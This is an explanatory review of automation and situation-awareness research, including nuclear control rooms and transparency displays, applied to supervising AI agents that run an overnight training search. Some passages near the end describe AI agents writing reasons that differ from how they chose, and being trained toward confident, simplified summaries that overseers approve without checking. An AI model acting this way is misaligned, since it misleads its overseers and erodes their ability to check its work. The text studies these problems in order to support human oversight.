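Thirty students played a simple game in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Students earned a reward for eliminating a box and received a penalty if it reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate all of them, so playing involved generating possible strategies, selecting one and carrying it out. The researchers compared ten ways of dividing this work between the student and a computer.

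Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times and the student had to play by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the game three times and asked SAGAT questions about perception, comprehension and projection.

| Level of automation | Who generates strategies | Who selects one | Who carries it out | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
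| 1. Manual control | Student | Student | Student | Lower |
| 2. Action support | Student | Student | Both | Lower |
| 3. Batch processing | Student | Student | Computer | Lower |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Student | Both | Lower |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Student | Computer | Lower |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Higher |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Student | Computer | Lower |
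| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Higher |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer | Higher |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Higher |

(At level 9 the student still shares the monitoring. At level 10 the computer does that too.)

Only comprehension differed significantly between the levels of automation, and it was higher when the computer made or shared the selection. Students who watched a fully automated game had a better idea of which boxes mattered most and how much work was done than students who played by hand.

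Kaber and Endsley attribute this to students having less time to follow the game when they also had to select a strategy. They suggest that these students may have had too little time to perceive the boxes. This explanation is awkward because perception scores did not differ significantly.

The experiment had sixty awareness trials across ten levels, an average of six per level, so it could easily have missed an effect on projection. It was also a poor test of whether people stop monitoring, because the students knew that someone would question them and had no other commitments during those ten minutes.

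Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, extended the work by switching automation on and off during the task. Awareness was again better when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or carrying out the plan. Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, appears to describe the same experiment. Thirty people played the game at one of five levels of automation while also watching a gauge, and the automation was on for anywhere from none to all of the time.

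The level of automation affected awareness, but the share of time the automation was on made little difference. If being out of the loop in itself weakened awareness, more time out of the loop should have weakened it further. However, the sessions were too short to show much about a supervisor who is away for a whole night.

Both sets of results make sense if automation removes some of the work that helps people understand a situation but also gives them more time to follow it. The extra time helps a lot in a game with more boxes than anyone can handle. It also seems to have helped in a 2009 experiment in which people supervising several uncrewed vehicles had higher awareness and lower workload with automation than without it. It may help less in a slower task, such as planning a route. The overnight search is slower still, and the researcher benefits from the time her agents save only if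 she uses some of it to read their logs.

### Eighteen experiments together

In 2014, researchers published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They tested the claim that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall.

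Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by each outcome. They treated conditions that did not differ significantly on an outcome as tied. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose an experiment compares manual control with two degrees of automation. Awareness is significantly higher under manual control than under either degree of automation, and the two degrees are tied. Of the three pairs of conditions, two show lower awareness with more automation, none shows higher awareness and one is a tie. Tau is the number of pairs showing higher awareness minus the number showing lower awareness, adjusted for the tie: (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2), or −0.82. It would be the same whether automation had lowered awareness slightly or eliminated it, as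 long as the differences were significant.

The team averaged these values across experiments:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The performance results support the lumberjack effect, but 14 of the 18 experiments used student participants. Later work with professional operators in nuclear simulators has challenged the effect.

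The result for awareness is weaker. The precise average is −0.294, and the p-value of 0.049 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence that automation lowers awareness. A two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give about 0.10. Recalculating the one-tailed p-value from the eleven values of tau gives 0.0503, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Such a trivial difference changes whether the result is significant, so its significance should count for little. The team also urged caution because there were few experiments.

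Awareness fell with more automation in five of the eleven experiments, showed no relationship in four and rose in two. It rose in Endsley and Kaber's experiment with the boxes (0.60) and its 2004 successor (0.26), and fell in Endsley and Kiris's experiment (−0.84). Endsley or Kaber worked on four of the experiments, and those four split evenly, so differences between laboratories' methods can't fully explain the disagreement.

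The average also combines very different kinds of evidence. Some experimenters used SAGAT, while others asked people to rate their own awareness, and those ratings can rise just because the work has become easier. The team also counted certain mistakes as signs of poor awareness, such as following the machine's wrong advice or missing a problem it had failed to report. That risks circular reasoning, since a person can follow bad advice for other reasons. The meta-analysis has only one awareness score for each experiment, so it can't show whether perception, comprehension or projection fell.

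### The step from analysis to action

The team's most influential finding came from a separate analysis of six experiments in which the lower degree of automation only helped people gather or analyse information, while the higher one also helped them select an action. In these experiments, the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. The team concluded that people are much more vulnerable to failures once a machine starts choosing actions, perhaps because making the choice themselves supports awareness.

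This would matter for the overnight search, in which the agents choose the next recipe. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a complete failure, and members of the team had run both. Only three measured awareness, which fell with automation in one and showed no relationship with it in the other two. The average was −0.24, no stronger than the −0.29 for all eleven. So the apparent boundary is in people's performance, with little sign of it in their awareness. Endsley and Kaber's students even understood the game better when the computer did the selecting.

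### Whether awareness speeds recovery

Six of the experiments in the meta-analysis measured both awareness and performance after a failure. In three, both got worse with more automation. In one, neither changed. In another, performance after a failure got worse while awareness stayed the same. In the experiment with the boxes, awareness improved while performance after a failure showed almost no overall trend.

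Even the three experiments in which awareness and recovery both got worse don't show that one caused the other. Automation could lower awareness and separately slow recovery, for instance by letting people get out of practice.

Some results of the experiment with the boxes are also hard to reconcile with the idea that awareness matters most. Students recovered worst after batch processing and automated decision making, in which they had lined up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Yet automated decision making was one of the four levels with the best comprehension. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students were concentrating on future tasks and ignored the failure in front of them. A supervisor may understand a situation well and have a plan for the next hour, but still be slow to notice that the system carrying out the plan has stopped.

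Taking part in the action may therefore help people in a way that understanding it does not. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber report that people benefited most from automation that carried out the task for them, as long as it worked, but that this kind of automation also slowed their recovery the most when it failed.

### A ship on autopilot

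Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues tested projection separately in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (2023). Sixteen students without boating licences steered a simulated cargo ship by hand along one route through a Danish fjord and let an autopilot steer it along another. Half of the students had a heavier load of small extra tasks, such as remembering a number. The researchers froze the simulation three times on each route and asked two questions about each level of awareness.

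Projection scores were significantly lower on autopilot (one-tailed p = 0.0001), but perception (p = 0.089) and comprehension (p = 0.24) scores were not. The extra tasks also lowered awareness, and automation did not offset this.

The probes make this result less convincing as evidence that automation harms projection most. For the two projection probes, students had to give the distance to the next waypoint, where the ship would change course, and say what the change would be. An electronic chart showed the distance and the planned route, so students could answer both from memory without predicting anything. People need these facts to make the next turn when steering by hand but not when using autopilot.

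The loss could still be dangerous if the autopilot failed just before a turn. But the probes did not test whether students could foresee something that wasn't on the chart, such as another vessel crossing their path. The comprehension probes have a similar weakness. Students had to report the ship's position and the depth of water under it, and the screen displayed the depth.

Students using the autopilot were also significantly worse at saying how many vessels were nearby, although the overall drop in perception was not significant. They did better on a control question about buildings on the shore, so they seem to have spent more time looking at the scenery while the autopilot steered.

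Müller-Plath and colleagues did not test whether projection fell by more than comprehension did, and finding a significant effect on one but not the other doesn't establish that the effects differ. Their students did, however, lose track of what the ship would do next. Endsley and Kaber's students did not do significantly worse on projection at any level of automation, but they only had to watch a small screen that showed everything that mattered.

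### Whether overseeing AI agents degrades the overseer

These experiments lasted minutes or hours and used simple machines. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the out-of-the-loop argument to AI agents and extend it over a much longer period. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents weakens the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision requires.

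The claim develops what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is to step in when needed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that a person overseeing an agent often has to pursue her own goal, approve the agent's actions and judge their safety at once, while the agent produces more than she can read.

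They ran no experiment of their own, and their evidence supports some parts of the claim better than others.

They have reasonable support for the view that people find it hard to stay engaged while supervising agents. They cite developers who call the work "stultifying", and interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found developers relying on an agent's plan instead of watching what it did. These accounts show that supervision is often shallow, but not that it gets worse with time, because nobody measured the same people earlier.

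To support the view that people lose skills, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research about people who use AI to do a task. In one study, people who wrote essays with a language model had lower connectivity between brain regions than other writers, which they describe as initial evidence of a cognitive cost. That difference alone doesn't show that the people who used the model became worse at writing. A lasting loss would have to appear later, when they write without it.

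Using AI also differs from overseeing it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents blur the distinction, since the person who asks for the work is usually the one who approves it. This is a fair description of most coding agents, but a weaker basis for conclusions about someone whose main job is to check an agent's work and who might improve with practice.

Mitchell and colleagues' most speculative idea is a feedback loop, though they don't report a case in which it has happened. Developers may train agents partly on whether users approve of their work. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident, simplified summaries, which would make users even less careful.

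They discuss the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that approving an agent's actions is harder than judging a search result, that reports of fading attention are becoming more common, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. Approving actions is indeed harder, but more reports of difficulty don't show that people fail to adapt. Rapid progress could also make agents easier to supervise if they made fewer mistakes or explained their actions better.

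There is some evidence that supervisors adapt over a short period. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with a coding agent, programmers caught more silent faults in the second round, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. This feedback may explain the improvement. The researcher finds out whether her agents chose a good recipe only after a training run lasting weeks, so she could supervise many searches without learning much from her mistakes.

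Mitchell and colleagues define situation awareness as perception and comprehension, leaving out projection. Yet they conclude that, without better support, users will approve actions whose consequences they can't anticipate. This forecast may be right, but the studies they cite do little to test how well people predict what agents will do.

One of their proposals, planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, could help to test the rest of the claim. Researchers could repeat this with the same people for a year to see whether detection declined. They would also need a comparison group who neither oversaw agents nor did the underlying work, because anyone who stops writing code for a year is likely to get worse at finding faults in it. If the two groups declined equally, lack of practice would explain the decline, and overseers could protect their skills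 by regularly doing some of the work themselves.

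## Control rooms in nuclear and process plants

Nuclear operators maintain their skills by regularly practising in a simulator for faults they may never meet at work. They also hold licences, work in crews and know their plant well. Studying them is therefore a good way to test whether findings from students in short laboratory tasks apply to professionals.

### What the operators supervise

In a nuclear power plant, refinery or chemical works, the parts of the process all affect one another, often slowly. If a pump stops, temperatures and pressures elsewhere may drift for minutes before they leave their normal range, and each then sets off its own alarm. One fault can therefore produce dozens of alarms, and the operators have to work out what links them.

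Automation makes most of the routine adjustments. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a talk about four simulator studies, lists the automatic devices in one simulated plant. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations and protections keep values within operating and safety limits, programs switch groups of components on or off in sequence, and interlocks block actions in safety-critical situations.

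Operators have to keep track of the automation as well as the plant. Laitio, Savioja and Lappalainen, in *Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, call this "automation awareness". It has the same three levels as situation awareness in general.

A typical crew has a shift supervisor, a reactor operator and a turbine operator, who follow procedures for almost everything they do. The simplest computerized procedures only display the text. Others show live plant data beside each step and check whether its conditions are met. The most advanced can also operate equipment and work through a series of steps on the operator's command.

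### How a controller can hide a leak

Suppose an automatic controller keeps a tank half full by adjusting its inlet valve. Water normally flows in and out at 50 litres a second, with the valve half open. A pipe below the tank starts to leak 10 litres a second, so the controller opens the valve to 60%. The leak grows by 5 litres a second every hour, and the controller keeps opening the valve to match. The tank stays half full for eight hours. By then the leak has reached 50 litres a second and the valve is fully open, so the level begins to fall as the leak keeps growing.

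An operator who watches only the level would read it correctly but not suspect a leak. If she compared the flow into the tank with the flow to the turbine, she could find the leak within minutes. If she also followed the valve's position, she could predict when the controller would reach its limit. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists this kind of problem as an automation failure, although the controller in this example works as its designers intended.

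### SACRI: asking which way the plant is moving

In nuclear and process plants, trends matter more than single readings. In the 1990s, researchers at Halden, a Norwegian centre with a full simulator of a nuclear control room, developed a measure based on trends, the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI). Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø describe it in Garland and Endsley's conference proceedings. They adapted it from SAGAT, so it also involves freezing a simulation and having operators answer questions from memory.

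SACRI covers 35 parameters, such as the water level in the pressuriser, the vessel that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. For each parameter, researchers can ask how it has changed recently, how it compares with its normal value, and how it will change over the next few minutes. A computer picks 12 of these 105 questions at each freeze, and the operator chooses from fixed answers such as "increase", "same" and "decrease".

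The researchers then compare the answers with the simulator's logs. If a parameter has drifted significantly, reporting the drift is a hit and failing to report it is a miss. If it hasn't, reporting a drift is a false alarm and reporting none is a correct rejection. They combine the results using signal detection theory to measure separately how well people distinguish real changes from steady readings and how readily they report a change.

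The score, A′, depends on the hit rate H (the share of real changes reported) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of steady parameters reported as changing). When H is at least as high as F, the usual formula is:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect performance gives 1. Suppose three operators answer the same 12 questions, and half of the parameters have really changed:

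| Operator | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 10 of 12 | 0.90 |
| Cautious | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 8 of 12 | 0.83 |
| Jumpy | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 12 | 0.83 |

The cautious and jumpy operators have the same A′, but the cautious one would miss most developing faults and the jumpy one would waste time on faults that don't exist. SACRI therefore includes a separate score for response bias, the tendency to say that something has changed.

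Collier and Follesø report four small studies. A licensed crew from the Loviisa plant in Finland scored better than unlicensed staff at Halden. Among six Halden staff, the scores closely matched the researchers' earlier ranking of their competence. Scores also dropped just after a disturbance began, which suggests that they reflect people's grasp of the plant's current state and not only their general knowledge of it, which a fault wouldn't reduce.

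One of the studies also compared scores for the past, present and future, and found no significant correlation between them. Collier and Follesø take this as evidence that SACRI measures separate components of awareness. If so, an operator who knows how the plant has behaved may not know what it will do next. But the comparison used only about a dozen sets of scores, too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation.

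SACRI's main weakness is that it does not score comprehension. At each freeze the researchers also asked operators how they saw the situation in relation to their goals, but they used those answers only to help interpret the results. An operator could get a high score by reporting every trend correctly without realising that one leak had caused them all.

### Later measures from Halden

Halden researchers and their colleagues later developed separate measures for monitoring and diagnosis. The Process Overview Measure uses questions to assess what operators learn from monitoring the plant, while measures of "scenario understanding" assess how they diagnose disturbances. In two full simulator experiments with very different ways of running a plant, the Process Overview Measure detected differences that agreed with other results.

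They also checked its inter-rater reliability, which is how far different experts agree when they score the same material. The experts have to decide how large a drift must be before an operator should have noticed it, and if they disagree, an operator's score depends on who marks it. The researchers judged the agreement adequate. Diagnosis was harder to rate consistently, at least at first. In one experiment, the researchers left out the ratings for the first four crews because they had since retrained the experts.

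### Eight crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, used a Halden experiment from 2002 to test the lumberjack effect, the claim that more automation helps in routine work but makes failures worse. Eight licensed three-person crews each worked with four versions of a procedure system, one manual and three increasingly automated.

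Each session began with a test of the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant. The crew spent about half an hour opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that the relief valves controlled by these pilot valves had closed. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve, called a block valve, to stop the flow. The plant then had another disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical fault, and finally an automatic reactor shutdown. Both events brought the pressure relief system into use again, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve under growing pressure. The stuck valve and the disturbance differed between sessions.

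The researchers measured awareness with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ). After the session, operators rated how important each of eight parameters had been, and the researchers counted how often the operators agreed with experts about which parameters mattered.

| Outcome | Change as automation increased | Fits the lumberjack effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Response time after the fault | No significant change | No |
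| Task performance after the fault | No significant change | No |
| Workload | No significant change | No |
| Awareness (IPAQ) | Higher | No, the opposite |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worse | Yes |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulties | Worse | Yes |

Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

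The rise in awareness was less certain than this suggests. The overall difference in awareness between the four versions was borderline (p = 0.05), although a test for a steady upward trend was clearer (p = 0.01). The reported effect size for awareness, 0.30, comes from the trend test, while those for the two ratings, 0.41 for cooperation and 0.20 for out-of-the-loop difficulties, come from overall comparisons of the four versions. An overall comparison would give an effect size of only about 0.11 for awareness.

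### Whether it was a fair test

Four researchers, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis behind the lumberjack effect, objected to this conclusion. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue that the experiment did not properly test the effect, because a valve stuck but the procedure system kept working. In a proper test, the procedure system would have disappeared, recommended a wrong step or failed to report the stuck valve. A working system might well help a crew deal with a fault in the plant, and a more automated one might help more.

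Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), defends their original conclusions. They have also pointed out that the stuck valve left a condition in the procedure unmet, so the automation could not continue. To the crew, this must have looked much like an automation failure. The experiment is therefore relevant to whether people can take over when automation stops, but it doesn't show whether they would notice bad advice from the automation.

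The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it could test only the losses that the lumberjack effect predicts, not the gains. An earlier experiment in Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 talk tested both. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no significant effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. But most participants were unlicensed engineers, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the automated procedures.

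The 2020 study had only eight crews, so it could easily have missed a difference in performance. *The Harder They Fall* adds data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size (a statistical power of 0.94), but found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This is a good answer to the concern about sample size, though a smaller effect could still exist.

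Wickens and colleagues' most important objection is that IPAQ partly tests general knowledge of the plant and misses the operator's knowledge of its changing state, which SAGAT would measure. For example, an operator may know that the position of a relief valve is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

General knowledge alone can't easily explain why scores rose with automation, because the same operators used all four versions in random order. But a more automated procedure might raise IPAQ scores by drawing attention to the parameters that matter, without making operators any better at tracking the values. Operators also filled in the questionnaire at the end, after seeing the consequences of the stuck valve several times, so their answers are weak evidence of what they understood when it first stuck.

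Jamieson and Skraaning respond that experienced operators continually update their understanding, and that the valve was a recurring problem rather than an isolated event the operators had to recall. They chose the questionnaire partly to avoid interrupting the work. They also object to a double standard, since the meta-analysis itself accepted indirect measures of awareness. This objection is fair, but it weakens the evidence on both sides.

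The operators' own ratings are hard to dismiss. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserved more weight because the questions were directly about being out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that the operators may have disliked the automation or found it unfamiliar. Self-ratings can mislead, but the usual worry is that automation makes people overconfident by making their work easier. These operators reported more difficulty with more automation, although their performance did not measurably suffer. They may have noticed a real loss of control that the scenarios weren't demanding enough to expose.

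### Other experiments with professionals

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning look at the four experiments in the meta-analysis that didn't use students, and find little support for the lumberjack effect. Awareness didn't fall significantly with automation in any of the three experiments that measured it.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the meta-analysis treated any non-significant difference as a tie. One of the three studies had six participants, and another had three in each automation condition. A study that small will usually produce a tie whether or not automation affects awareness. Wickens and colleagues accuse Jamieson and Skraaning of listing the weaknesses of studies that support the effect while overlooking the weaknesses of studies that contradict it.

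In a 2009 Halden experiment, automation started up a simulated plant from cold and brought it to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers looked for moments when crews had fallen out of the loop, using awareness scores, performance, video, interviews and the judgement of an expert who pressed a button when a crew seemed to lose track. They identified 17 probable cases and 127 in which the crew appeared to be in the loop. They then examined the 17 more closely and concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. This suggests that professionals can supervise even highly automated plants for a while, but Jamieson and Skraaning describe the study as exploratory.

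Jamieson and Skraaning's reanalysis of a 1998 experiment raises a more basic problem: so many devices act at once in a real plant that "more automation" may have no single meaning. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had developed six realistic scenarios and classified them by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classifications by measuring how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how much operators did by hand. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification. Researchers can still compare versions of one procedure, as in the experiment with the stuck valve, but comparing levels of automation across whole plants is much harder.

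### Different ways for automation to fail

The argument about the stuck valve led the same researchers to ask what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to help explain how people perform. Skraaning's 2024 talk sets out the resulting categories:

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Elementary | The automation loses power or has a programming error |
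| Systemic | A faulty sensor misleads the automation, or a controller hides a failing component |
| Breakdown in human–automation interaction | The automation enters a mode that the operator doesn't know about |
| Human or organizational slip | Poor training leaves the operator with the wrong mental model |

Skraaning cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of automation that worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable data.

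There are good reasons to expect some differences in how people respond to each kind of failure, although critics reply that nobody has shown any. A supervisor has a chance to notice that automation has stopped when it loses power, but when a controller masks a leak, the display may look normal until very little time remains. Laboratory studies rarely test the second situation. Kanaan and Donmez's review of automated driving research, for example, found only two studies that used a systemic failure.

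Halden has begun experiments on systemic failures with a simulated small reactor. In the example Skraaning describes, the automation masks faults in the plant and keeps controlling the plant to its own targets, while separate automatic systems counteract each other. Operators take part one at a time, which is less realistic than using a full crew but allows a closer look at how one person copes.

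The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three large experiments in which novices performed common control-room tasks, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators to see whether the findings would generalize. A similar comparison could help settle the dispute over the lumberjack effect. Researchers could give students and licensed crews the same procedure system, make it recommend a wrong step, and use SACRI to ask both groups how the plant's state would change.

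### What trained crews add

The control-room experiments so far show that losses found among students do not necessarily occur in professionals. They do not show that automation leaves professionals' comprehension and projection intact, because the main study used a questionnaire about which parameters mattered and did not test whether participants could predict what the plant would do next.

Crews may cope better because they know the plant, because three people are watching it, because they have rehearsed the procedures, or because the process is slow enough for them to catch up. The experiments can't separate these explanations, but the answer matters for supervisors who have only some of these advantages. The researcher running the overnight search has plenty of time and may know her field as well as any reactor operator knows the plant, but she has no crew and no rehearsed procedure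 for a night when the agents' scores look good for the wrong reason.

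## Whether showing the machine's reasons and plans restores awareness

The researcher might manage without a crew if her screen showed her what the agents were trying to do and why. This kind of design, called transparency, shows the supervisor what an automated system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares transparency with another remedy for the out-of-the-loop problem, giving people back some of the decisions. That should keep them aware, but they lose part of the benefit of automating the work. A better display would be what Wickens calls a "free lunch" if it could restore their awareness while the machine kept making the decisions.

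### Goals, reasons and predictions

Many designers of displays that show a machine's reasons and plans start from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed it for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), adapting Endsley's three levels. A display at the model's first level shows the agent's state, goals and proposed actions. The second level adds the agent's reasons and the constraints it considered, and the third adds its predictions and their uncertainty.

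A display for the overnight search might look like this:

| SAT level | What the screen shows | What the researcher still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | Goal: the highest score in a one-hour test. Next: an even earlier cut to the learning rate | Whether this goal serves the full training run |
| 2. Reasons | Earlier cuts raised the score in 14 of the last 16 runs | Why they raised it |
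| 3. Predictions and uncertainty | Best score by morning: 63.0, give or take 0.5 | What a score of 63.0 is worth in a run lasting weeks |

Even if every line on this screen is true, the researcher could read them all without realising that the search has gone wrong. Displaying the information described by the SAT levels does not ensure that a person has the knowledge described by Endsley's levels.

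Transparency and awareness are easy to confuse because their levels correspond. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a short review, pairs each SAT level with the matching level of awareness. A report by the Australian defence research organisation DST Group goes further and defines transparency as the operator's awareness of what an agent does, decides and intends. Under that definition, a transparent display would necessarily make people aware, so experiments could not test whether it does. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining transparency as a quality of the interface.

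They also don't think a supervisor always needs all three levels. Someone in a hurry may decide well enough from the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasons.

Chen and colleagues judge a display by the decisions people make with it. A supervisor can go wrong by rejecting good advice (disuse) or accepting bad advice (misuse). A display can therefore succeed by lowering people's trust in an agent, if it reveals that the agent is unreliable.

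### Choosing between an agent's plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with people who directed uncrewed vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative, and the participant chose one.

Each participant completed three sets of eight missions, each set with a different display. One display gave basic information about the plans, another added the agent's reasons, and the third also included its predictions and uncertainty. In each set, the agent's first choice was wrong for three missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

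With more transparency, participants accepted more of the good recommendations and rejected more of the bad ones, without taking longer to decide. Neither their workload ratings nor their eye movements showed any extra effort, although Chen and colleagues had expected workload to rise as displays showed more information.

This is encouraging for the researcher, who also knows something that her agents' scores don't reflect. If the agents show her what they based a choice on, she is more likely to notice what they left out. But Mercado's participants made one decision at a time, and their agent was wrong often enough that they kept checking it.

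The experiment measured participants' decisions rather than their situation awareness. Participants could have chosen the right plan by comparing two figures on the screen, without much idea of how the mission would unfold.

A presentation on research using the SAT model, published by the National Academies, reports the same pattern of better performance without significantly more workload. It also reports that people's trust in the agent tends to rise with transparency, which is desirable only if the agent deserves that trust.

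### The first time the advice is wrong

Wickens describes a test of transparency in air traffic control, based on experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore. The 48 participants all had some experience of the work. A computer recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. It was right for several blocks of traffic, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another.

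Half of the participants had only the usual radar view from above, which conveys altitude poorly. The others also had a side view showing the aircraft's altitudes. Participants without the side view resolved far fewer conflicts when the advice first failed than when it was correct. The side view removed much of this loss and slightly improved routine performance. It also raised scores on SAGAT probes, such as one about the relative altitude of a particular flight.

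The side view doesn't show how the computer chose its advice, although it seems to improve awareness without a drawback. Wickens counts it as transparency because it shows the raw data that the automation is processing. It would probably help controllers who had no automation, and people who could see altitudes were unsurprisingly better at answering questions about them. Still, it let participants check the advice against the positions of the aircraft instead of relying on the computer's explanation.

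### Seventeen experiments on transparency

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work published from 2000 to the start of 2021, and found 17 that met their criteria. Only nine measured situation awareness. Five of these found some improvement and four found none.

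The five studies had mixed results. Two studies of uncrewed aircraft found that awareness improved overall. A third, in which people watched a robot accompany a squad of soldiers, found better comprehension and projection but gave no overall result. In a fourth, a helicopter study, awareness improved on SAGAT but not when people rated themselves with SART. The fifth, a set of experiments with nuclear operators, found an improvement only on SART, the weaker measure.

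Projection is also hard to test this way. If a display includes the agent's forecast, people can answer a question about the future by remembering that forecast, as the students on the simulated ship could.

The evidence on decisions is better. Of the experiments in which people judged an agent's proposals, three found that transparency improved their accuracy and one found no difference. No study found that accuracy fell. Transparency usually added little effort, and only two studies found higher workload. In one, people's gaze rested longer on the fuller display. In the other, they had more text to read and reported more physical demand.

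The effect on speed was less consistent, and in at least one experiment people took longer to respond to an agent's plans. Airline pilots who reviewed a computer's proposed diversions checked less for themselves when the display was more transparent. They may have needed to check less, or a good explanation may have made them less careful.

In one experiment, a robot announced what it saw and how it was responding. In one condition, it also explained that it was turning to avoid a collision. The added explanation made no difference to awareness, probably because people could already guess why a robot would steer around an obstacle.

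Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with nuclear operators are the most relevant to someone supervising a whole night's search. In the first two, displays showed automatic activity beside the equipment it affected, and operators responded faster to faults and found the work less complex. They rated their own awareness higher only when the system also announced which equipment had failed and why.

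In the third experiment, an automatic agent started up the entire plant. Separate screens showed its progress, past activity and upcoming actions. Operators with these screens were no more aware of the plant than operators without them, and they detected fewer deviations in it. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the new screens drew their attention. A researcher could likewise spend her ten minutes at eleven o'clock reading a good account of the agents' plans and never look at the training runs.

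Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency is promising when people respond to a system's proposals, or supervise it and step in. They found no clear pattern for people who only monitor. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other non-experts. The experiments also typically compared a sparse display with progressively fuller ones, so they can't show whether the reasons themselves helped or whether any relevant extra information would have.

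### Whether the displayed reasons are the real ones

In a typical experiment of this kind, the designers know how the agent chooses. If it ranks plans by speed and coverage, a display of speed and coverage shows what the ranking depends on. But an AI agent built on a language model writes its own reasons, which may not describe how it reached its choice. Transparency can help the supervisor only if the displayed reasons and plan match what the agent does.

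The researcher can check the plan against the log of runs, at least afterwards. This is worth doing because the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often relied on an agent's plan without watching the work.

Reasons are harder to check. Suppose the agents write that they chose an early cut because it stabilises training, when they would have chosen anything that raised the score. The log would look the same if the stated reason were true. To test it, the researcher could give the agents results in which early cuts scored well but made training unstable. If they kept choosing early cuts, stability was not the deciding reason. She would have to repeat the test several times to rule out chance.

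A false explanation can leave a supervisor worse off than no explanation. If she believes the agents are trying to keep training stable, she will expect them to stop making earlier cuts once training becomes unstable. Without an explanation, she would at least know that she couldn't predict whether they would stop.

A successful check may also go out of date. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that retains information between sessions changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced an update. They argue that opacity, adaptation and delegation to other agents all erode an operator's mental model.

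Another approach is to show what the agent has changed instead of its reasons. Chou and colleagues gave eight developers a live diagram of their project beside the usual chat with a coding agent, and gave eight others only the chat. Parts of the diagram blinked while the agent worked on the related files, and the parts it had changed stayed highlighted afterwards.

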